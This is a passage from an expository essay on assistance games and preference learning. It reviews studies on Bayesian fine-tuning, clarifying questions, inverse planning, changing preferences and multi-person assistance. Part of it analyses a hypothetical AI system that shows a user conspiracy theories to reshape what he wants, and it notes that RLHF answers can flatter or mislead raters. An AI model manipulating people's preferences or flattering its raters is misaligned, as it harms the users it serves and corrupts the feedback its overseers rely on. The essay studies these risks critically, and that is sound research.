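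The researchers tested two other explanations for Gemma's improvement. To check whether any wrong answers would help, by keeping the model from memorising, they replaced 40% of the correct answers with random errors. Final accuracy was only 45%. To check whether the model had just learned that all kinds of user were equally common, which was true in this experiment, they tried teachers with other priors, including one roughly the opposite of Gemma's own. The resulting models still reached 71% and 66%, so a correct prior helps but accounts for only part of the improvement.

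The hotel and shopping results matter more for the hypothesis, because the models had trained only on flights. Hotels are an easy test, with the same task structure but different features. The shopping task used descriptions of real products and users with goals such as a machine-washable shirt, and it has too many possible preferences for anyone to write a Bayesian Assistant for it. From the first round to the fifth, the models trained on Bayesian guesses improved by 10 to 14 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 for the untrained models. This suggests they learned something general about using feedback. They still did clearly worse than models trained on shopping, and for Qwen the advantage over training on correct answers wasn't statistically significant.

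Training language models on small environments is promising for CIRL. Researchers can compute exact posteriors only in such environments, but a model trained on them may be able to apply the same kind of updating in larger ones.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model could imitate Bayesian reasoning without having anything like a belief about the user. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the models from the flight experiment, mainly Gemma. Two of its authors also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent check.

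They first used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activations. The probes recovered a good approximation of the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about each feature from the Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses, starting in the middle layers. The probes recovered a worse approximation from the Gemma trained on correct answers and essentially nothing from the untrained Gemma.

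A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also tried changing the beliefs:

1. Collect 500 conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant had the strongest beliefs about one preference, such as a liking for low prices.
2. Average Gemma's activations over these conversations to get a typical pattern for that belief.
3. Blend this pattern into Gemma's activations during a different conversation.
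4. Check whether Gemma's recommendation changes when the Bayesian Assistant's would change under the new belief, and stays put when it wouldn't.

On the last step, the Gemma model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77% and the one trained on correct answers scored 52%, while random guessing would score 50%. When the researchers put the first model's belief patterns into the second, the second model's score rose only to 61%, so the two models also differ in how they use beliefs. Putting in a random pattern of the same size had hardly any effect.

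When the Gemma model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses got the flight wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Bayesian Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. Its uncertainty also tended to be high in the same cases as the Bayesian Assistant's (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.30 for the model trained on correct answers). Reordering often affects language models, but on this task, reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to the model's accuracy.

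This is good evidence that a language model can hold a distribution over preferences and act on it. But the distribution covers only four features, which the researchers chose, and Gemma learned it from a program that already had the right hypothesis space. The experiment doesn't show that training on internet text gives a model such beliefs.

### Real travellers

Most of the flight experiment can't test whether text supplies a useful prior. The simulated users were as likely to want long flights as short ones, and expensive flights as cheap ones, so knowing what people usually prefer didn't help.

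Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to play the user. Each stated their preferences and then chose from five sets of flights. The untrained models did well with these people from the start, which fits the hypothesis. Untrained Gemma's accuracy was around 60% on simulated users with preferences that real people had stated, compared with 37% on all simulated users.

However, the untrained models didn't improve as they saw more of a person's choices. In one test, the researchers replaced people's actual choices on new flights with the ones their stated preferences implied. Before it had seen any choices, untrained Gemma predicted preferences decently and better than the other Gemma models, but it then got worse from round to round.

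The trained models improved with each round, and those trained on Bayesian guesses beat those trained on correct answers. But the trained models outperformed the untrained ones only in some model families. This is partly because people's choices matched their own stated preferences only 60% of the time, and possibly also because of how the training worked.

The Bayesian Assistant treats every taste as equally common, so a model trained to imitate it may lose some useful information about what real travellers prefer. An obvious next step would be to train the model to imitate an assistant whose prior is based on real people's preferences.

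The Bayesian Assistant also did worse with real people than the models trained on its guesses. It permanently rules out a set of preferences after a single inconsistent choice, so one careless click can eliminate the correct set. In simulations where users chose wrongly between 10% and 60% of the time, Gemma, one of the models trained on its guesses, also outperformed it. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of language models. But a Bayesian Assistant that used Boltzmann rationality would also tolerate occasional mistakes, so some of the advantage probably comes from the original assistant's weak model of how people choose.

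### Asking instead of watching

An assistant that can talk can ask about someone's preferences instead of waiting to observe five purchases. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes and then predicted their decisions. The 388 participants each worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked yes-or-no questions, asked open-ended ones, or made up examples for people to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing articles.

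GPT-4's predictions generally improved after the questions, though for email addresses the improvement was significant only when GPT-4 had made up examples. Questioning did better than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when speed was also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on every subject, although the study was too small to establish this for stealing bread. People found answering questions no more tiring than writing, and usually less tiring.

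One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Questions can help because people can often recognise what they want without being able to describe it in advance, as with the simulated robot's backflips.

The study is less useful as a test of uncertainty. GPT-4 gave a probability that the person would say yes, and its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Harriet wants to read an article. A model that reports 70% scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a model that reports 100% scores 0.70. This scoring rewards overconfidence, so a good result doesn't show that the model's probabilities were well calibrated.

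GPT-4 also chose its questions by following a prompt to ask informative ones. Unlike Robbie with the hotel, it didn't calculate what an answer would be worth. It couldn't decide when to stop asking, either.

### Learning when a question is worth asking

Ordinary RLHF usually judges one reply at a time. A clarifying question looks like a poor reply on its own, because it doesn't do the task. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by what happens later in the conversation. A second language model, which knows the user's goal, plays the user for a turn or more after the reply, and then

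score of a reply = average of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

over the simulated continuations. This is close to the recipe that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for chatbots, with a hidden goal and a simulated user. But the engagement term comes from a language model that judges how interactive the conversation was, which isn't the same as what the user wants. A person in a hurry may want very little interaction.

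The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared it with the original model and with one prompted to ask questions. The figures below are for one version of CollabLLM, tested with simulated users.

| Measure | Original | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the document to the user's target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
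| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with one of the three assistants, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. People took longer with the model that was only told to ask questions than with CollabLLM, and one complained that it kept repeating the same questions. CollabLLM had a milder form of this problem: one participant said it asked for information they had already given.

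In a separate test of how well the models chose when to ask, Wu and colleagues gave them questions about a passage of text, some ambiguous and some clear.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

CollabLLM asked for clarification far more often than GPT-4o, whether the question was ambiguous or clear. GPT-4o was 3.5 times as likely to ask about an ambiguous question as a clear one, while CollabLLM was only 1.9 times as likely. So the training seems to have made the model more willing to ask without making it much better at telling when asking is worthwhile. That may still be an improvement if a wrong guess is worse for the user than a needless question.

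Language models can often tell that a question is ambiguous, but they rarely ask for clarification before answering. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tests this by asking models to judge whether a question is ambiguous, then giving them the same question to answer. They become even less likely to ask for clarification when the prompt includes retrieved documents, whether or not the question is ambiguous. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it resembles the one in untrained Gemma, which could describe a user's preferences better than it could act on them. The paper recommends training that rewards models for asking and for admitting uncertainty, as well as for accurate answers.

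### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

If a language model has useful knowledge but handles beliefs badly, engineers can leave the beliefs to another program. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes CLIPS, which combines what a person does with what she says. Inverse planning means working backwards from behaviour to the goal that would explain it, much as IRL works backwards to a reward function. In simplified form,

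P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

A planner computes the second factor by working out what someone with each goal would do. A language model helps compute the third by estimating how natural her words would be if she had that goal. The system then picks the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain possible.

Suppose Harriet is making either soup or a cake, and she asks a robot to bring "the bowl". There is a soup bowl and a mixing bowl, and her words fit both equally well. But she has just taken out tomatoes, which she would do 40% of the time when starting soup and 10% of the time when starting a cake. If both goals were equally likely before, the probability that she is making soup is now 80%. Bringing the wrong bowl would waste ten minutes, and carrying both would waste three. Bringing just the soup bowl would waste 0.2 ×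 10 = 2 minutes on average, so the robot should bring only that bowl. If the probability of soup were only 60%, bringing just the soup bowl would waste four minutes on average, so the robot should bring both. A system that kept only its best guess about her goal would bring the soup bowl in either case.

CLIPS inferred goals more accurately than the systems its developers compared it with, and its judgements resembled people's. It stays uncertain about a person's goals and acts on that uncertainty, so it meets those two requirements more directly than any chatbot does. It still needs somebody to supply the possible goals. Its developers say it needs more work before it can handle many goals, and they leave asking clarifying questions to future work.

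In a rougher hybrid from the flight experiment, Qiu and colleagues took Gemini 1.5 Pro's stated beliefs about the user and calculated the recommendation themselves, which raised accuracy from 51% to 57%. This method can fail when a model's stated beliefs are not the ones it acts on. After training on Bayesian guesses, Qwen recommended the right flight 68% of the time, but the flights implied by its stated beliefs about the user were right only 36% of the time. Inspecting those stated beliefs would therefore have been a poor way to find out which beliefs it acted on.

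### This person or the typical person

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* gives a reason to expect language models to produce typical answers. A model trained to predict text should favour outputs that are common in general, and its estimates of how well each output fits the evidence are imperfect. It can therefore produce a common output even when the evidence is enough to identify a different one as correct. If the same thing happens with preferences, it will harm people whose preferences are unusual.

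Gemma showed this pattern before it was trained on Bayesian guesses. Qiu and colleagues measured how far each simulated user's preferences were from those Gemma expected, on a scale that ran to about 2. Gemma's final accuracy fell by roughly ten percentage points for each unit of distance. After the training, accuracy no longer fell with distance, so training can remove a language model's pull towards typical preferences.

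*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), Google's own summary of the paper, slightly overstates the evidence when it says that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers did predict that people would prefer cheap flights, but Gemma's mostly predicted that they would have no preference about price. In the paper's examples, it is the human participants who tend to pick the cheapest flight for everyone.

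On this evidence, the typical-answer reading fits small untrained models fairly well, and the usable-distribution reading fits the same models after the right training, at least for shopping and travel. Neither result settles the question for the much stronger models in use in 2026. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests whether newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, follow preferences a user revealed earlier in a long conversation. A language model grades each answer for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general quality, and its grades correlate closely with human ones (0.88 overall). This is a sensible test of memory and tact, but a model can get full marks without estimating how likely it is to be wrong about preferences it hasn't seen.

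A better test for an assistance game would require the model to give probabilities. It would include people with unusual tastes, let the model watch or question them, and check whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. It would also include cases in which asking would waste the person's time. The flight experiment comes close, because it measures learning about unusual people and compares the model with an exact posterior, but its users cared about only four things.

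Even a model with well-calibrated beliefs about Harriet would need a reason to act on them for her benefit. The Gemma model trained on Bayesian guesses recommends good flights because it imitates a program that maximises the user's expected reward. CollabLLM's training rewards finishing the task and being engaging. If Harriet would rather finish the essay herself, a chatbot might infer that from what she has written and still write it for her.

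## What all these methods assume about the person

The human in a CIRL game has one fixed set of preferences and acts on it, if imperfectly. Most of the methods that learn from real people make similar assumptions. They explain a person's choices with one set of weights, one score for each answer or one kind of traveller. In the game with the mugs, Harriet's mood could change every morning, but the robot's actions could not affect how it changed.

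Some of these assumptions only keep the mathematics manageable, and better algorithms could work without them. Others would cause problems even if the machine had complete information about the person.

### Preferences that the assistant can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when an assistant's actions can change what a person wants. Russell is one of the authors. Their model replaces the fixed θ of CIRL with one that can change at every step, according to

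T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability of the next state of the world, s′, and the person's next preferences, θ′, given the current state s, her current preferences θ, and the assistant's action a. Here θ also includes her beliefs and moods, because they affect how she judges what the assistant does.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He becomes a conspiracy theorist at the next step if it shows them, and returns to his usual self if it doesn't. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions very differently.

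| Action | Score from the usual Bob | Score from Bob the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | +10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Suppose each step is a day, and Bob scores each day by the preferences he has that morning. Over ten days, leaving him alone scores a total of 100. Showing him conspiracy theories every day scores −100 on the first day and 100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800. A system that maximises his satisfaction will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he starts out strongly against it.

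Planning less far ahead would protect Bob. Over two days, showing him the theories earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, and showing them earns more only if the system plans at least three days ahead. But short-sighted planning causes other problems, such as clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system that plans only for today will always choose it.

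Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Drawback of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bob on each day | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Rewards making him easier to please |
| Bob at the end | Becomes a conspiracy theorist | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Bob at the start | Left alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
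| Bob as he would have been without the system | Left alone | Gives up on helping him change for the better |
| Bob on each day, but the system must not alter how he develops | Left alone | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |
| Bob today, ignoring later days | Left alone | Limits what the system can do, and still allows clickbait |
| A version of Bob that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to decide which version is right |
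| Every version of Bob, who must all find the system at least as good as inaction | Left alone | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

Several of these rules seem to work for Bob, but the paper then gives a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The rules that protect Bob don't get Diana to exercise, and the rules that do also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A designer could choose the right version of each person by hand, but not for a system that talks to people about everything.

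One could reply that the numbers omit the difference between the two cases, which is that conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is good for people. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description would help, but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information. They also note that nudging Diana may be paternalistic. Whether it is paternalistic is an ethical question that data about her behaviour will not settle.

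Better inference wouldn't solve this problem, because the example already assumes that the system knows both versions of Bob and exactly how its actions affect him. A more elaborate reward function wouldn't solve it either, because somebody would still have to choose which rule it should encode. The paper proves that any of these rules can be turned into an ordinary problem with a single fixed reward, if the reward can depend on the whole history.

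Serving a person's original wishes can also go badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

Some existing systems already follow rules like these. A recommender that maximises clicks over time scores each day by the user's tastes on that day. In RLHF, people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that testing whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences can't show whether it respects people or shapes what they want.

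Russell raises a long-term version of this worry in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. He expects a well-designed machine to protect people's autonomy because they don't want to become dependent. It might sometimes refuse to tie someone's shoelaces, as parents eventually do with a child. But he also thinks people put so much effort into learning mostly because society needs them to, and that this habit could fade quickly once machines do all the useful work. If people then stopped caring about autonomy, a machine that followed their current preferences would have no reason to refuse such help.

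Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wishes change, without any theory of which wishes should count, and an assistant might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises. This seems a reasonable hope, but it means giving up the idea of an optimal assistant, which CIRL assumes.

### Preferences as the wrong target

The objection in Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, applies even if nobody changes their mind. They call the usual approach "preferentist" and identify four ideas behind it:

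- People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a reward or utility function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and engineers should design AI systems to do so.
- An AI system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of her preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

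Their main complaint is that "preference" is a thin concept. It captures which option a person ranks higher, but not why. The person's reasons draw on thicker concepts such as beauty, humour or health, which both describe and evaluate a thing. People construct their preferences from these values and reasons, often as they choose.

This affects how well a machine can generalise. Suppose Harriet treasures her chipped mug because her grandmother gave it to her. A robot that has learned only that she prefers the mug to a new one might start protecting all her crockery. If it had learned the reason, it would protect her grandmother's letters instead.

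Values can also be hard to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not find them equally good. If she did, a small bonus would settle the matter. Suppose she still can't decide after someone adds 1,000 dollars to one option. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality and a single reward function would model both choices as close to fifty-fifty and infer, perhaps wrongly, that 1,000 dollars means almost nothing to her or that she chooses nearly at random.

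Better algorithms can deal with part of this. A robot could score each option separately on each value and leave some pairs of options unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs those values against one another where she can, and then decides. They favour modelling people with "resource rationality", which explains many mistakes as sensible use of limited time and attention. They think this might avoid the problem of separating preferences from mistakes, because it restricts the kinds of mistake a learner can consider. But they acknowledge that a richer account of preferences is harder to learn and compute with.

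Critics of preference learning accept reward functions in narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework. In these settings people are usually willing to trade one value against another, so a single score can work. Much of the evidence for preference learning comes from choices of routes, flights and hotels, where its critics expect it to succeed.

One proposal is to align a general assistant with the standards that suit its role, rather than with a person's preferences. On this view, a good assistant is unsure what a person wants, helps her think through hard choices without pretending to know the answer, respects the values behind her requests, lets those values develop, and refuses to harm others. RLHF is said to work somewhat like this already, because the people who compare answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather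 than report what they would personally like to receive.

Russell could reply that his idea of a preference includes all this, since it covers which of two whole lives a person would choose. But a person may be unable to rank two lives, just as the migrant can't rank two countries. The proposal also leaves much of CIRL's task in place, because a robot that knows how a good assistant behaves must still learn which hotel Harriet would prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, and the role only determines what the assistant does with them.

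### Several people at once

A household robot usually serves more than one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang, Hadfield-Menell and Russell, 2020) extends the assistance game to this case. Each human has a private reward function, and the robot tries to maximise some combination of them, such as their sum or the reward of whoever is worst off.

In CIRL, Harriet has no reason to mislead the robot, because both want the same thing. When the robot serves a group, she can have a reason, because she still wants what suits her best. Suppose a robot sets the heating to the average of the temperatures that Harriet and her housemate choose while it is learning. She wants 21 degrees and he chooses 17. If she chooses 21, the robot will settle on 19. If she chooses 25, it will settle on the 21 she wants. He can exaggerate too, and then the robot learns little from their choices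 about what either of them likes.

Fickinger and colleagues showed that a person can gain from this kind of exaggeration when the robot uses the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes. Two simulated humans each demonstrated one path through a small grid, and the robot fitted a single reward function to both paths. The second human cared about two features of the grid. When the first human cared about only one of those two, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first cared only about a third feature, the second did better by taking a path that wasn't the best one for her, as Harriet did with the heating.

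How much she gains from this depends on how much the demonstration itself matters to her:

her total = α × (reward while demonstrating) + (1 − α) × (reward from what the robot does later)

If α is small, she can mislead the robot and lose almost nothing. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. Suppose the robot follows a non-random rule under which each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. When α is small enough, that rule must either limit the robot to two possible courses of action or let one person decide everything, whichever learning algorithm the robot uses.

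Their remedy is to make α larger. People take turns controlling the robot, so their demonstrations have real consequences and they lose something by misleading it. In an invented example, three housemates each choose the household's dinner several times. The robot then chooses one more dinner, counting each person's most frequent choice as a vote. Harriet's favourite dish is worth 10 to her and her second favourite 8. She might want to vote for the second to keep out a dish she hates. But to make it her most frequent choice over T turns, she would have to give up her favourite at least half the time, losing at least 2 × T/2 = T. The robot's single dinner can't gain her more than 10, so with more than ten turns, she does best by choosing honestly.

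This is slow, because the housemates choose at least 33 dinners before the robot chooses one. If the robot acts for as long as people demonstrate, they can again benefit from being dishonest. The paper shows that in a vote with three people and three options, demonstrating instead of announcing a choice removes the opportunity to manipulate the result for only a ninth of the possible preferences.

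Honest votes for a favourite also don't show how much people like the other options, so the robot can still choose badly for the group. To learn more, it can refuse to carry out a person's choice, which pushes her to reveal her second choice, then her third. With this method, the best possible total reward for M options is at most √(M log M) times what the robot achieves, up to a constant factor. Fickinger and colleagues describe these as fairly simple problems and consider the general problem open.

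Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that AI systems should aim to add up people's preferences. Even if most users would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, for example, it may be fairer to give the copyright holders a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead want the people affected by each AI system to agree on norms for it. This avoids comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, but people can still misrepresent their views when they negotiate norms.

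### Does CIRL only rename the problem?

Some AI safety researchers object that CIRL doesn't solve the hard part of the problem. Even if engineers don't have to specify what Harriet wants, they must still specify how the robot should learn it by choosing its prior and its human model. On this view, choosing a rule that infers the right preferences from behaviour is the original problem in another form, and the robot's uncertainty is a distraction. The paperclip example partly supports this objection, since the robot drew opposite conclusions from the same week of purchases under different human models.

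In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell describes several sources of evidence for the prior. People constantly interpret behaviour in terms of purposes. Someone who presses buttons on a cash machine and takes the notes is probably withdrawing money. If she steps back and does it again, she might be trying to get round the withdrawal limit, and if there is a camera crew, she is probably acting in a film. Books also contain a great deal of evidence, since novels show what characters choose and often why. Russell thinks a machine could build a general prior from such material and then refine it for each person, for example after learning that someone is a vegan who voted for Donald Trump.

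He also argues that uncertainty makes the design safer. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning don't represent their objective, so they can't account for the possibility that it is wrong. A robot that is still learning its objective can, but this protection weakens as the robot becomes more certain, as it does in the off-switch game.

The objection seems right about where the difficulty lies, but it understates how much has changed. A written objective has to be right about Harriet, whereas a learning rule has to be right about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. One rule can serve millions of people with different tastes, and it can use evidence that nobody had when it was written. Researchers can also test it on people whose preferences they already know. Defenders have compared CIRL to the rocket equation, which showed how a trip to the Moon might work but left nearly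 all the work to be done. The comparison is generous, because we know the rocket equation is correct, but we don't know whether a good enough rule for learning preferences exists.

Hadfield-Menell claims less for the theory than the objection assumes. In 2021, he told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that assistance games are above all a tool for analysis, not a method for building systems. They let researchers study how well a given human strategy and a given robot strategy work together, and which designs tolerate human mistakes. He said that building current AI systems as solutions to assistance games would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because existing methods could not make the necessary inferences about people's goals. He did expect benefits for ordinary systems, which could pursue goals that are hard to measure and would allow for people to keep correcting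 them.

He also called CIRL the simplest base case. The real game between people and AI, he said, has many players, changing rewards and much hidden information. On this view, the missing pieces are problems for research, and he thought the most valuable one to work on was better estimation of uncertainty about what people want.

In later work, Russell, Carroll and colleagues go further and question whether a person has a single "true reward function" to find. Even if she does, they argue, a machine could recover it only by correcting for every bias in her behaviour, or by getting her judgement when she was fully informed and thinking perfectly clearly, and they consider both unrealistic. So there will always be a gap between what Harriet wants and what the machine has learned, and that gap will cause some of what looks to the machine like a change of mind.
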